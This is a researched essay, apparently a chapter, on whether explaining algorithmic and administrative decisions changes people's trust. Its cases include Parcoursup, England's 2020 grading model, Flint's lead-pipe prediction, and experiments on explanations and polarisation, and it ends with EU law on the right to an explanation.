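University applicants in France can see in advance the weight each programme gives to each criterion and its access rate from the previous year, according to a government answer to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Since 2018, most have applied through a national platform called Parcoursup. A committee of teachers at each programme ranks the applicants and publishes the weights. In 2025, 980,000 people applied to nearly 25,000 programmes, according to a parliamentary review published by the Assemblée nationale.

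The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur's *Bilan de la procédure d'admission 2025* (2025) reports how school-leavers judged the procedure:

- 76 percent thought it was clear.
- 72 percent said Parcoursup had helped them judge their chances.
- 53 percent thought it was transparent.

These results suggest that many people understand the steps but don't feel they can see how the decision works. Published weights explain the rule, and that kind of explanation had little effect in the German university vignette. An applicant can know how much a committee values grades and still not know why it ranked her 400th.

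The survey behind the 2025 figures, CSA's *Baromètre Parcoursup 2025* (2025), covered 1,005 new school-leavers, including some who had not been admitted to any programme. They answered in August and September, after most results were known, so their answers probably reflect their own results as well as the procedure.

Figures on perceived fairness are harder to find. In a debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mardi 10 février 2026* (2026), the deputy Maxime Michelet cited a 2022 Ipsos poll in which 28 percent of users thought the procedure fair and 83 percent found it stressful. Comparing the 28 percent with the later 53 percent doesn't show whether perceived fairness has risen or fallen, because the first question was about fairness and the second about transparency. The pollster also changed, with Ipsos running the official survey in 2021 (Ipsos' *Opinion des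 néo bacheliers sur Parcoursup* (2021)) and CSA running it by 2023 (CSA's *Baromètre Parcoursup 2023* (2023)).

Politicians on the left and right still criticise the platform. The parliamentary review found that it continued to arouse distrust although the government kept changing it in response to criticism. In a bill published by the Assemblée nationale (2025), left-wing deputies called it opaque, unequal and deeply stressful, and Michelet, who is on the right, told the chamber in 2026 that many pupils still found its workings opaque. The left-wing deputies also called it a tool for social sorting. More detailed criteria would not address that objection, because it is an objection to selecting students in this way at all.

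### England's exam grades in 2020

In England, pupils learned how the authorities had worked out their grades only when they got them. The government had cancelled the 2020 exams because of the pandemic, including A levels, which pupils take at 18 and universities use to select students. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have got and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, designed a statistical model to adjust the grades. According to the Economics Observatory, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had told Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades as close as possible to that of previous years.

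For most classes, the model started from the school's grades in the subject in recent years. It adjusted them if the current pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous pupils had. It then assigned the resulting grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them.

Suppose a school has a class of 20, and 10 percent of its recent pupils got an A, 40 percent a B and 50 percent a C. This year's pupils have slightly better earlier results, so the model moves 5 percent of the grades from C to A.

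| Grade | Teachers' grades | Model's grades |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 pupils (ranked 1 to 6) | 3 pupils (1 to 3) |
| B | 9 pupils (7 to 15) | 8 pupils (4 to 11) |
| C | 5 pupils (16 to 20) | 9 pupils (12 to 20) |

The pupils ranked 4 to 6 drop from A to B, and those ranked 12 to 15 drop from B to C. Seven of the 20 get a lower grade than their teachers gave them, and nobody gets a higher one. Nationally, nearly 40 percent of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' grades.

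The harm was most obvious for very able pupils at schools with average results. If nobody at a school had recently got the top grade, the model might not award one, however good that year's best pupil was. In *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, Ofqual describes analyses to identify such pupils, which it had considered before the results came out.

Ofqual published a great deal, but most of it came late and was hard to follow. In July 2020 it showed tables of expected results at an online event. *Ofqual's Summer Symposium, Slide 12* (2020), published by the higher education think tank HEPI, criticised the tables for unexplained blanks and for rows whose order changed between tables. On A-level results day in August, Ofqual published its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, which includes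 a long section on the method.

Specialists also struggled to understand how grades were computed. FFT Education Datalab's *A-Level results 2020* (2020) found that Ofqual's 319-page report described the process in some detail but not in full, and that the reports sent to schools raised more questions than they answered. The research group had to update its own explainer on the morning of 14 August to clarify a point. Ofqual also released computer code, but Education Business reports that it was not the final version, because each exam board had to adapt it to its own systems.

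Within days of the A-level results, Ofqual gave every pupil the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's. In its report on outlying pupils, it apologised for the distress and conceded that the grades "did not command public confidence". That December, it announced three more evaluations in *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020), too late to affect anyone's view of the original grades. Ofqual did not use the model again. Teachers decided the grades in 2021, and exams returned in 2022.

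A better explanation might have reduced the confusion, but I doubt it would have saved the model. The individual reason for the pupil ranked fourth in the class would have been "Your teachers ranked you fourth, and we allowed your school three As." She could have understood that at once, and it would have given her a stronger argument against the grade. A purpose explanation about keeping standards steady from year to year would have been true, but it would have given her no reason why she should be the one to lose an A.

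The grades themselves clearly mattered. The protests came after pupils saw them, and Ofqual responded by improving the grades rather than the explanation. Pupils could also compare the official grade with their teacher's, which made it unusually plain when a result fell short of what they expected. René Kizilcec's experiment on student grading directly tests the effect of such gaps.

But disappointment alone can't explain the scale of the reaction. In ordinary years, many pupils get lower grades than their teachers predicted, and the government does not withdraw the results. A pupil who disputes a grade can normally have her exam re-marked, but in 2020 there was no exam to re-mark, and her grade depended on how earlier pupils at her school had done. The model also relied on teachers' grades for very small classes, which are more common in private schools, so private school pupils were more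 likely to keep the grades their teachers had given them. A clearer report would have made it easier to see both the use of earlier pupils' results and the advantage for small classes.

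## What happens when utilities and city services explain who is served first?

After a storm, during a drought or when there are many potholes, a utility or city has more work than its crews can do, so it ranks households. Most low-ranked households will still get their power or repair, only later, which ought to make a low rank easier to accept than being refused a benefit or school place.

Suppose a storm brings down two power lines and the company has one crew. Repairing the main line takes 8 hours and reconnects 2,000 homes. Repairing a side street's line takes 2 hours and reconnects 10. If the crew repairs the main line first, 2,000 homes wait 8 hours and 10 homes wait 10 hours, a total of 16,100 hours without power. If it starts with the side street, the total is 20,020. A company that minimizes the total therefore leaves the 10 homes without power for 10 hours, though it could have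 reconnected them in 2.

A utility restoring power can give the households that must wait a short, true reason that has nothing to do with how deserving they are. A housing authority that ranks a moderate illness below a severe one cannot. But people on a side street still without power can see lit windows across the road, whereas a refused housing applicant rarely knows who got the home. People still waiting for power may also wonder whether the crew will ever come, and if the money runs out first, being last on the list amounts to a refusal.

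### Finding lead in Flint

In 2014, state-appointed managers running Flint, Michigan, began drawing the city's drinking water from the Flint River to save money. According to Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026), the improperly treated water damaged old pipes and released lead, and the city did not switch back for 18 months. Much of the lead came from service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water main. In 2016 the city began replacing those made of lead or galvanised steel, but it did not know which homes had them.

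*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes a model built to find the dangerous pipes. The city's records, including more than 100,000 handwritten index cards, were incomplete and often wrong. Using results from homes where crews had already dug, the model identified which facts about a home, such as its age, value and location, tended to go with a dangerous pipe, and estimated the probability of one at every other home. Crews could then dig where the probability was highest, and the results of each dig improved later estimates. Digging up a safe pipe and burying it again cost about $2,500, half the price of replacing a dangerous one.

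The model never fully determined whose pipes were replaced first. Abernethy and colleagues say it had less influence on replacements than on sample digs, because replacements were politically and logistically harder. In choosing the first 200 homes, the city looked for high lead readings, pregnant women, children under six, veterans and elderly people. A resident who asked why a neighbour's pipe was replaced first could have received any of several true answers.

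### A year of digging up copper

In 2018 the city gave the work to an engineering firm, AECOM, which did not use the model. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) attributes this to the firm's own way of setting priorities. WaterWorld's *Lead Pipes and Machine Learning* (2019), a trade magazine's summary of reporting in The Atlantic, adds that residents had complained about crews replacing their neighbours' pipes but not their own. Under political pressure, Mayor Karen Weaver and city administrators told AECOM to dig up every home on selected blocks.

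The table uses WaterWorld's counts. The last column applies the contractors' prices from Webb and colleagues: $5,000 for a replacement and $3,000 for a dig that finds a safe pipe.

| Year | How the city chose homes | Homes dug up | Dangerous pipes found | Cost per pipe replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | With the model | 8,833 | 6,228 (70%) | about $6,300 |
| 2018, to mid-December | Without the model | 10,531 | 1,567 (15%) | about $22,000 |

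The rate fell even though the city still had lead pipes to find. Webb and colleagues report that in 2018 crews dug 1,565 times in the five voting precincts where they dug most, although the model had predicted dangerous pipes at only 5 to 35 percent of homes there. Crews dug 74 times in the five precincts where it had predicted 84 to 93 percent. The researchers were judging their own model, and two of them had founded a company to sell it, but the counts come from public records.

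Flint residents would have seen more digging in 2018 than in 2017, but crews removed only a quarter as many dangerous pipes. NRDC, an environmental group that had sued the city over its water, complained in *City Misleads Flint Residents* that the mayor was publicising the number of holes dug rather than the number of pipes replaced.

In 2019 the city agreed to go back to the model. Crews had to start with a list of up to 5,200 addresses that the model rated most likely to have dangerous pipes, according to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*. The share of digs that found a dangerous pipe rose again to 70 percent, as Ahmad reported in *Flint replaces more lead pipes using predictive model, researchers say*. Some residents were angry that the city had dropped the model. One of them, Arthur Woodson, told the city council, "They should've been using the model" (Water Online, 2019).

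### Why "probably copper" was not enough

Nobody seems to have sent Flint households a letter explaining their rank. According to NRDC's *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains*, residents could first see the predictions for their own homes in 2020, on an online map that NRDC and the researchers built after a resident asked for one. When residents complained in 2017, they could see their neighbours' lawns being dug up but could not look up the ranking, so the Flint case doesn't show whether a good explanation would have helped.

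A family that got a letter saying "Your home is unlikely to have lead" would have had good reasons to doubt it, including errors in the city's records. Among homes where crews had verified the pipes, about a quarter of those recorded as copper had lead or galvanised steel in some part of the line.

The family could not check the claim either. Part of a service line is visible in the basement, but the rest lies under the street. In Abernethy and colleagues' data, about three in five homes with copper on the house side had lead on the street side, though the citywide share was probably lower because crews had concentrated on homes likely to have lead. Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues* (2019) reports that city workers had wrongly recorded some pipes as all copper after exposing only part of them, and that Weaver then announced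 that the city would check every line.

An "unlikely" rating also left a real risk. In the researchers' data, about 77 of every 100 homes had a dangerous pipe. The model missed about 3 percent of those, or two homes, and correctly cleared about 17 of the 23 safe ones, so more than one in ten of the homes it cleared still had a dangerous pipe. (The paper appears to have swapped its two error rates, because only this reading fits its overall accuracy of 91.6 percent.) Citywide, where dangerous pipes were less common, the figure would have been nearer 3 in 100. Parents of a toddler might reasonably refuse to accept that risk when the family next door had found out for certain for free.

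Homes were skipped because digging there would probably waste money, and the crisis had started with an effort to save money. Weaver (2018) wrote to the state's environment department that it "must not prioritize cost before the health and safety of the people again". She later attributed residents' reaction more to distrust of the government than to distrust of the model.

Eric Schwartz, one of the modellers, welcomed the plan to check every line and argued that the model should still decide where crews went next. The prediction then only sets the order, so the city asks families to wait rather than to accept that their pipes are safe, which is much easier to explain. This approach works only if the city has the money to check every line, and the original programme had promised to replace only as many pipes as its funding allowed.

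Crews finished in the summer of 2026. Michigan Public reports a final count of about 31,930 addresses, of which 18,950 had copper pipes. "Probably copper" would have been true of most homes in Flint. Digging at the 18,950 copper addresses to make certain, at $3,000 each, would have cost roughly $57 million.

### What other households heard

Poor communication could keep even good news from reassuring residents. CBS News' *Flint's still-unfinished lead pipe replacement...* describes Jeffrey Bell, who watched crews replace his neighbours' pipes and asked about the house he shared with his elderly mother. Workers told him the house was not on their list but that another contractor probably had it. His mother kept calling the city and buying bottled water. Eventually someone told them that, according to the records, the city had checked the line in 2017 and found it fine.

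Bell said he had "even more questions now". His doubts were reasonable, because the city had kept such poor records that a judge ordered officials to reinspect thousands of excavated properties. Nearly 700 homeowners turned down a free replacement. They had not lost out in any ranking, and a better explanation of who came first would probably not have changed their minds.

Newark, New Jersey, had more than 20,000 lead pipes to replace, and its contractors went block by block. This order needed almost no explanation because households could see the crew getting closer. It suits a city where lead is common, but where most pipes are copper, crews would dig up many that don't need replacing, as they did in Flint in 2018. Newark also made replacement compulsory and threatened to turn off the water of anyone who refused, so residents' cooperation is weak evidence that they thought the order fair.

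Other cities have since bought predictions from the Flint modellers' company. Toledo, Ohio, planned to present its results at public meetings and on a map. A local nonprofit working with the city welcomed the chance for residents to contribute what they knew. No published study seems to have measured how residents reacted to seeing the prediction for their own home.

### Photographs of mended potholes

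The closest field evidence that residents respond to seeing a city's work comes from Boston. In *Surfacing the Submerged State*, Buell, Porter and Norton (2017) studied a phone app for reporting potholes, graffiti and broken street lights. The city notified residents when it closed their requests, and from September 2014 workers could attach a photo of the finished job. Only some crews did, so residents got their first photo at different times, and the researchers could compare each person's reports before and after it.

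Among 21,786 users over 25 months, people who had received a photo sent 59.8 percent more requests, in 37.7 percent more categories. The increase in requests was about 0.4 a month on a base of about 0.7. It was largest in the first month and was no longer statistically significant after eleven months.

The city wanted more reports and counted them as engagement, but the app did not record trust. Photos were also not randomly assigned. People could get one only by sending a request, so a first photo would tend to arrive when they were already reporting a lot, which may explain some of the early jump.

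The effect also depended on the share of a person's requests that the city had resolved. The researchers estimated that photos increased reporting most among people who had seen about 84 percent of their requests resolved, and reduced it among people who had seen less than about 60 percent resolved. Only 3 percent of the people who got photos were below that level, so the evidence that photos can reduce reporting is weak.

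In a separate experiment, Buell and colleagues recruited 125 people in and around Boston, with an average age of 23, and showed each person one of three versions of a website about repair requests.

- One version gave only the total numbers of new, closed and open requests.
- Another added a map with pins for requests that residents had opened, or the city had closed, the day before.
- The last also put a pin on every older request that was still open.

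The map of recent requests raised trust in government by about a third of a standard deviation compared with the totals alone. Adding the backlog removed most of that gain but did not lower trust below the totals-only level. With around 40 people per version, these estimates are rough.

Neither study gave anyone an individual reason for being ranked last, such as "Your street has little traffic, and we are repairing bus routes first." The photo went to people whose pothole the city had filled. At the end of the app study, 12,865 of 92,707 requests were still open, and the people who had made them got no photo of the work they were waiting for. Visible work can raise trust without any such reason, even when the work is going badly. In 2018, Flint could have sent residents photos of crews digging, although most would have shown copper pipes that didn't need replacing.

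### Planned power cuts and water shortages

The evidence on planned power cuts and water restrictions is even thinner. No published experiment seems to have given some households a reason for the order of the cuts and withheld it from others. Tyler and Degoey (1995), in *Collective Restraint in Social Dilemmas*, studied the 1991 Californian water shortage and found that people were more willing to support the conservation authorities if those authorities used fair procedures. Esaiasson and colleagues' objection to much of the older research applies here too, since people who already supported the authorities may have been more inclined to call their procedures fair. The finding also concerns general support for the authorities, not how households viewed their place in a queue.

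Rotating outages would be a good subject for such an experiment. Suppose a power company is 5 percent short of electricity on a hot evening. It divides its customers into 20 groups and cuts power to one group at a time, for an hour each. After 20 hours, every group has lost an hour, and the company can truthfully call the burden equal. If the shortage lasts three hours, only three of the 20 groups lose power. Homes that share a line with a hospital may never lose power.

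The company could explain that it cuts power to some households to keep the whole grid from failing. A similar statement of purpose reduced calls to customer support in the experiment on declined purchases. But a household in one of the three groups already knows that somebody had to lose power, and would want to know why its group went first. If the company had drawn the order by lot and published it before the summer, it could answer that question, and the household could check whether the outages followed the published order.

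## Do explanations divide people rather than reassure them?

If a power company publishes its outage order before the summer, most households will probably ignore it. A family in the first group to lose power may read it closely and ask why homes on the hospital's line are exempt. Some researchers describe uneven reactions like these by saying that explanations polarise people, but the word can mean quite different things. Suppose successful housing applicants rate the authority's decision at 6 on a 7-point scale, refused applicants rate it at 3, and the authority then explains itself. "Polarise" could mean that

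- the gap between winners and losers widens, for example because refused applicants drop to 2 while successful ones stay at 6;
- the explanation has opposite effects on different people, for example raising refused applicants to 3.5 and lowering successful ones to 5.5, which brings the two groups closer together;
- people drift apart according to what they already believed, for example because applicants who want priority for locals approve of the points for living in the town and the rest object, whether or not they got a home.

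### A lower grade than expected

The best-known evidence on the gap between satisfied and disappointed people comes from an experiment in Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016). An incident in a large university class prompted it. Students noticed that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. The instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, which calmed them, but they were upset again when the instructor announced both the original and the adjusted grades.

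Kizilcec recreated this in an online course whose participants graded one another's essays. Software combined the grades each essay received and corrected for harsh or careless graders. The 103 learners in the analysis also graded their own essays, which showed what grade they expected. Kizilcec counted their expectations as violated if they had graded themselves more than two points above the grade they received.

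Each learner saw one of three messages next to the final grade. The shortest was a single sentence stating that this was the grade from their peers, and it didn't mention that software had adjusted it. Another explained that the software had corrected for the graders' bias and accuracy. The fullest also gave the raw grade from each peer and showed how the software had changed it. Learners then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

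| Message | Learners | Trust, disappointed | Trust, satisfied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 39 | 3.02 | 4.18 | 1.16 |
| Explanation of the method | 34 | 3.72 | 3.70 | −0.02 |
| Explanation and raw grades | 30 | 2.77 | 3.89 | 1.12 |

Explaining the method closed the gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied learners. Compared with similar learners who got the single sentence, disappointed learners trusted the system 0.70 points more and satisfied learners trusted it 0.48 points less. Kizilcec treats the drop among satisfied learners as no real change, which is reasonable with so few people. But a rough calculation from the reported averages suggests that the rise among disappointed learners could also be chance. The reported statistics imply that only about 20 disappointed learners were in the one-sentence group and 15 in the raw-grades group.

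There is stronger evidence that the size of the gap depended on the message. If it did not, chance would produce differences this large between the gaps about one time in 30.

Adding the raw grades brought the gap back, but no larger than before, so even the least successful explanation did not divide learners more than the single sentence did. It did leave both groups slightly less trusting than the single sentence had. Kizilcec suggests that the numbers may have confused learners, who reported understanding the system better with the explanation alone. The numbers may also have turned their attention from the method back to the result. A learner who sees that one peer gave the essay a 9 and another a 4 has something new to question, as English pupils did in 2020 when they compared their official grades with their teachers'.

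The explanation that worked also contained good news, since it presented the adjustment as a way to remove unfairness. Kizilcec thinks the explanation may have needed good news to work, and many public agencies have none to give.

### The theory that fell apart

The main finding of *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) is that explanations had opposite effects on different people, which the subtitle calls "polarizing effects". Springer and Whittaker built a web page that judged how positive or negative a piece of writing was and showed the result on a gauge. One version also coloured each word to show how it had affected the score.

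They first watched 12 students use it. The title comes from a student who thought the gauge worked by comparing positive and negative words, and who became less sure after seeing the colours. Another student had called the gauge inaccurate and untrustworthy, but the mistake made sense to them once they saw that it scored words one at a time and had scored "my best friend" as positive in a passage about the friend's arrest.

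Springer and Whittaker then asked 41 online workers to write at least 100 words about an emotional experience. Participants rated the mood of their own writing and the gauge's verdict on it, both on a 7-point scale. The difference between the two ratings is the expectation violation, V. They also rated the gauge's accuracy from 1 to 7. The researchers summarised the results in an equation, in which T is 1 for people who saw the coloured words and 0 for people who saw only the gauge:

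accuracy = 6.991 − 1.736V − 1.406T + 1.057TV

The coloured words changed the rating by −1.406 + 1.057V (the difference between T = 1 and T = 0). This change is zero when V is about 1.3, so the colours lowered ratings among people who agreed with the gauge and raised them among people who disagreed with it by two points or more.

| Expectation violation (V) | Rating, gauge only | Rating, with coloured words | Difference |
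|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.99 | 5.59 | −1.41 |
| 1 | 5.26 | 4.91 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 3.52 | 4.23 | +0.71 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 3.55 | +1.77 |

Without the coloured words, people who fully agreed with the gauge rated it 5.2 points higher than people who were three points away from it. With the words, the difference was 2.0 points. The explanation had opposite effects on different people, but it brought their opinions closer together. In *What Are You Hiding?*, a shorter paper on the same experiment, Springer and Whittaker (2018) wrote that transparency "compressed" people's views of the gauge's accuracy, which describes the result better than "polarizing".

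The equation is weak evidence. The standard errors printed beside the coefficients do not match the p-values, so the coefficients are a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their precision. People who agreed with the gauge and saw no colours gave it almost the maximum rating, so their ratings had little room to rise. People also lose nothing by disagreeing with an emotion detector.

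People also did not divide neatly into two camps. Participant 30 complained that the gauge had counted "thrilled" as positive in "I was not thrilled", but still concluded that it "did a good job on the whole". Springer and Whittaker quote the complaint as an example of errors undermining confidence, and the conclusion as an example of an explanation restoring it.

The coloured words changed the rating by −1.406 + 1.057V, so their average effect depends on how often the system surprises people. They would lower the average rating by about 0.9 points if V averaged 0.5, and raise it by about 0.7 if V averaged 2. Springer and Whittaker also conclude that explanations may damage the reputation of an accurate system and improve that of an inaccurate one.

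This seems to make some people's opinions more realistic and others' less so. The software behind the gauge explained only a quarter of the variation in mood in the researchers' tests, so a rating of 5.6 is arguably more sensible than 7. But the coloured words doubled the rating from people whom the gauge had badly misread. In the British credit card experiment, fuller explanations similarly made people more willing to accept refusals that the researchers had designed to be wrong.

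### Losing, winning and being surprised

The grading and mood experiments measured whether an outcome surprised people, not whether they lost, and the two can differ. A housing applicant who knows that 2,000 people want 200 homes may not be surprised by a refusal. A family that expected to get its first choice of school easily may be annoyed by its second, which another family would celebrate.

In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) had 929 people judge AI systems that shared out resources in four scenarios. They varied whether the result was favourable and whether people got little, moderate or excessive information about how the system decided. Whether the result was favourable was the strongest predictor of perceived fairness, trust, acceptance and willingness to use the system. The amount of information made no difference on average.

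An average effect of zero can hide opposite effects. Kizilcec also found no average effect, although disappointed learners trusted the system about 0.7 points more with one message than with another. Esch and colleagues do show that the gap between winners and losers is large even without an explanation, so an explanation would need a large effect to close it.

Older research gives little reason to expect explanations to widen the gap between winners and losers. Fair procedures usually narrowed it in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review and left it unchanged in the Swedish experiments. The main exception is that losing can lower people's self-esteem more when the procedure is fair.

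A recent experiment on a fake dating site is relevant to the same worry. Yuan Sun and colleagues recruited 227 single people in the United States, according to *To explain or not?*, Penn State's announcement about a paper in the April 2026 issue of *Computers in Human Behavior*. The site promised that it normally produced five "Top Picks" for each user, then gave some people five, some two and some ten. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that people who get fewer matches than they expected may think something is wrong with them.

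People who got the promised five trusted the site without an explanation. Those who got ten trusted it more after a short one, while those who got two needed more detail. This fits the conclusion of Kizilcec and of Springer and Whittaker that explanations matter most when a result is unexpected, but it also shows that a pleasant surprise can call for one. Kizilcec could not test this, because few learners had given themselves a lower grade than their peers gave them. The finding is plausible for public services too, since a family paid twice its usual benefit may well worry that the office will want the money back.

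Among disappointed people, detail restored trust on the dating site, whereas raw grades destroyed it in the online course. The kind of detail may explain the difference. Raw grades gave learners new grounds for disputing the result, while a fuller account of how a site chooses matches may give people nothing to dispute. The announcement gives no effect sizes, so the difference between short and detailed explanations may also have been small.

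The clearest case of opposite effects in an actual allocation comes from *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019), in which 71 people in 23 small groups used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. A website explained the algorithm's standard of fairness, then showed what each person had entered and received. Finally, the groups could discuss and change the result.

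Explaining the standard did not make the division seem fairer. Showing the inputs and results made it seem fairer to some people and less fair to others. Letting the groups change the division made it seem fairer to people in general, partly because they discovered for themselves that no division would suit everyone.

The members of a group could see one another's shares, but a refused housing applicant usually cannot see how other applicants scored. An agency that published everyone's scores without names would put its applicants in a more similar position, so it might get the same mixed reaction. It could not copy the approach that worked best, in which people divided the shares together, because 2,000 applicants cannot meet to allocate 200 homes.

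### Reading for agreement

An explanation could also divide people if each reader notices only what fits an existing opinion, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Someone who thinks the housing authority favours newcomers might remember the one line in the letter that supports this and forget the rest.

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, measured the bias in people who used AI advice to make decisions. In one experiment, 607 laypeople decided whether to lend money to strangers, knowing ten facts about each, such as how patient or competitive the stranger was. Everyone got a computer's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and about half also saw how much each fact had counted towards it.

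Participants were already wary of very competitive borrowers, and the explanations confirmed that competitiveness made repayment less likely. This made them warier, and they often refused to lend to competitive people whom the computer predicted would repay. Those who saw explanations made the most profitable choice 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 63.1 percent for those who saw only the predictions. Participants had also relied heavily on how agreeable a borrower was, which the explanations showed to be nearly irrelevant. They relied on it less while they could see the explanations, but went back to it when the researchers took the computer away.

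The other experiment tested 153 experts from the German property industry, who estimated how much features such as a balcony added to the price of a flat. Their beliefs moved about 50 percent closer to the computer's explanation if it agreed with them about whether a feature raised or lowered the price. Experts who were unsure of their original belief showed no clear bias. Confident experts gave the explanation a weight of about 0.15 in their new belief when it contradicted them and 0.45 when it agreed.

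Confirmation bias of this kind does not necessarily make people disagree more. Suppose there are two confident experts, one who thinks that having many Green voters adds €300 to a district's price per square metre and one who thinks it takes off €300. To simplify the statistics, we can treat the weights as the share of the distance that each expert moves.

| Explanation | Agreeing expert, new belief | Disagreeing expert, new belief | Distance apart |
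|---|---|---|---|
| None | +€300 | −€300 | €600 |
| The feature adds €350 | about +€323 | about −€203 | €525 |
| The feature adds €650 | about +€458 | about −€158 | €615 |

Both experts move towards the explanation in each case. Their disagreement shrinks if the explanation is close to what one of them already thought, and grows slightly if it is much more extreme. The experts in the study did not move away from the explanation, which is what people often imagine when they hear that explanations polarise.

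Bauer and colleagues conjecture that explanations could cause social divisions. They give the hypothetical example of recruiters whose software sometimes counts being a woman against an applicant. Recruiters who already discriminate would feel vindicated and become more biased, while the others would ignore the explanation. The two experiments are consistent with this, but neither measured whether explanations increased divisions between groups.

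Trust in the system may divide people more than their opinions about borrowers or flats do. In an earlier working paper on the lending experiment, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) split participants by how accurate they thought the computer was. Those who thought it accurate learned from its explanations, and the rest hardly changed their views. If people read letters from public agencies in the same way, an explanation would persuade those who already trust the agency but not those who distrust it. The gap between the two groups would widen even though nobody had become more hostile.

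This is very indirect evidence about how people respond to explanations of public-service decisions that affect them. The lenders and property experts judged other people's cases, as officials do, and the researchers measured their beliefs about borrowers and prices, not whether they thought a decision was legitimate.

### Rules that people already disagree about

De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen (2022) argue in *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI* that explanations of contested policies provoke disputes. In their view, few people can assess a complex model, and whoever translates it into plain language makes choices that others can dispute. Models that learn from new data also change, so an explanation may go out of date. Even if an agency can explain every individual decision, people may object to the overall pattern.

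They then sort decisions by how politicised the subject is and how much the decision matters to the person. An explanation of a minor, uncontroversial decision will interest hardly anyone. An important decision will meet less resistance if the subject is uncontroversial, though a person who loses has an incentive to make it political. If a decision is both important and politicised, they expect an explanation to cause conflict, because people who oppose the policy "will always find an argument for their distrust".

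Three cases illustrate this. The Dutch system SyRI combined government databases to look for fraud and marked whole neighbourhoods as suspect. British immigration officials used software to decide which visa applications needed closer scrutiny, and critics feared this would mean "speedy boarding for white people". American courts used a company's risk scores to predict which defendants would reoffend, and a study showed that the scores rated Black defendants as higher risk.

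These three cases are weak evidence that explanations cause conflict. De Bruijn and colleagues chose them as failures of explanation, and describe the inner workings of all three systems as opaque. People objected to systems they suspected or knew to be unfair, and nobody compared their reaction with that of people who had received a good explanation. The prediction is also hard to test if opponents will always find something to distrust, because no explanation could then count as good enough. De Fine Licht's finding that the effect of openness varies with the policy area better supports the general idea, although that experiment did not involve algorithmic decisions.

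Explanations can also divide people in a simpler way, without bias or bad faith. Suppose the housing authority's refused applicants all rate the decision at 4.0 when they are given no reasons. The authority then tells them that applicants get 10 points for already living in the town. Locals think this is obviously right and raise their rating to 4.6. People who work in the town but cannot afford to live there think it is outrageous and lower theirs to 3.4. If the two groups are the same size, the average stays at 4.0, and a researcher who looked only at the average would report that the explanation had no effect.

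Everyone in this example has understood the letter correctly. They disagreed about who should have priority even before the authority wrote to them, but secrecy had kept them from knowing that the authority had taken a side. Councillors chose the 10 points, so applicants can reasonably take the matter up with them, though an official may see the resulting argument as a failure of communication.

Political parties could deepen the split. If one party had introduced the points for locals and another had opposed them, some applicants might judge the rule by their party's position rather than by the letter's explanation. Race could also matter, because people who have experienced discrimination by officials have more reason to look for it in a list of criteria. People who generally distrust government might see the letter as a cover story, even if other applicants believe it.

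Experiments that test explanations of public algorithms and report results by party, race or prior trust in government are hard to find. The comparison of benefit claimants with other people comes closest, but it did not test whether explanations narrowed or widened the gap between the two groups.

One reason for the shortage is that comparing groups requires large samples. If researchers split a sample in half and compare the effect of an explanation in the two halves, the margin of error is twice as large as for the average effect, so they would need about four times as many people to detect a difference as large as the average effect. Henning and Langenbach's sample might have been big enough to reveal a large difference between parties, but Kizilcec's was far too small.

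The available studies also leave out how people form opinions about public decisions. Nearly all the evidence on polarisation comes from studies of an online course, a mood gauge, a dating site, a lending game and property prices, in which each person reacted once and alone. Housing applicants talk to one another, and a local newspaper may print the points rule before most of them have opened their letters, so some will already have taken a side by the time they read the explanation. If explanations do divide people along political lines, this is more likely to happen through public argument than when people read their letters alone, and the existing experiments could not have detected it.

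## What should an agency that uses AI tell the people it decides about?

In many places, legislators and judges have required agencies to give reasons for their decisions so that people can understand and challenge them. The duty applies even if the reasons make people angrier, so an official there may not refuse people without giving reasons just to avoid an argument over the points for locals.

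### The legal minimum

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people special rights when a computer alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Where the law permits such a decision, they can also give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. An introductory passage in the law mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached. Such passages guide judges but are not binding, so lawyers long disagreed about how much an organisation had to explain.

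The EU's Court of Justice answered much of this question in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit standing too low. According to CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release, the organisation responsible must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that people can understand which of their data the computer used and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

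The table shows how this test applies to the housing authority's letters, assuming that a computer alone refused the applicant who had 62 points. The answers are an interpretation of the press release, and no court has ruled on letters like these.

| Letter | Would it probably pass? |
|---|---|
| Notice or empty explanation | No. She learns nothing about how the computer used her data. |
| Purpose explanation | No, for the same reason. |
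| Rule explanation | Probably not. She learns what kinds of fact count, but not what the authority has on file about her. |
| Counterfactual explanation | Doubtful on its own. She learns about one fact and may never hear about the others. |
| Individual reason | Probably. She can see each fact and the points it earned. |
| Full disclosure of the code | Not on its own. |

Explaining the purpose calmed customers whose purchases a company had blocked, but it would not meet the court's standard. Giving the individual reason, which German participants rated fairest overall, probably would, so an agency can often satisfy both the court and applicants with the same letter.

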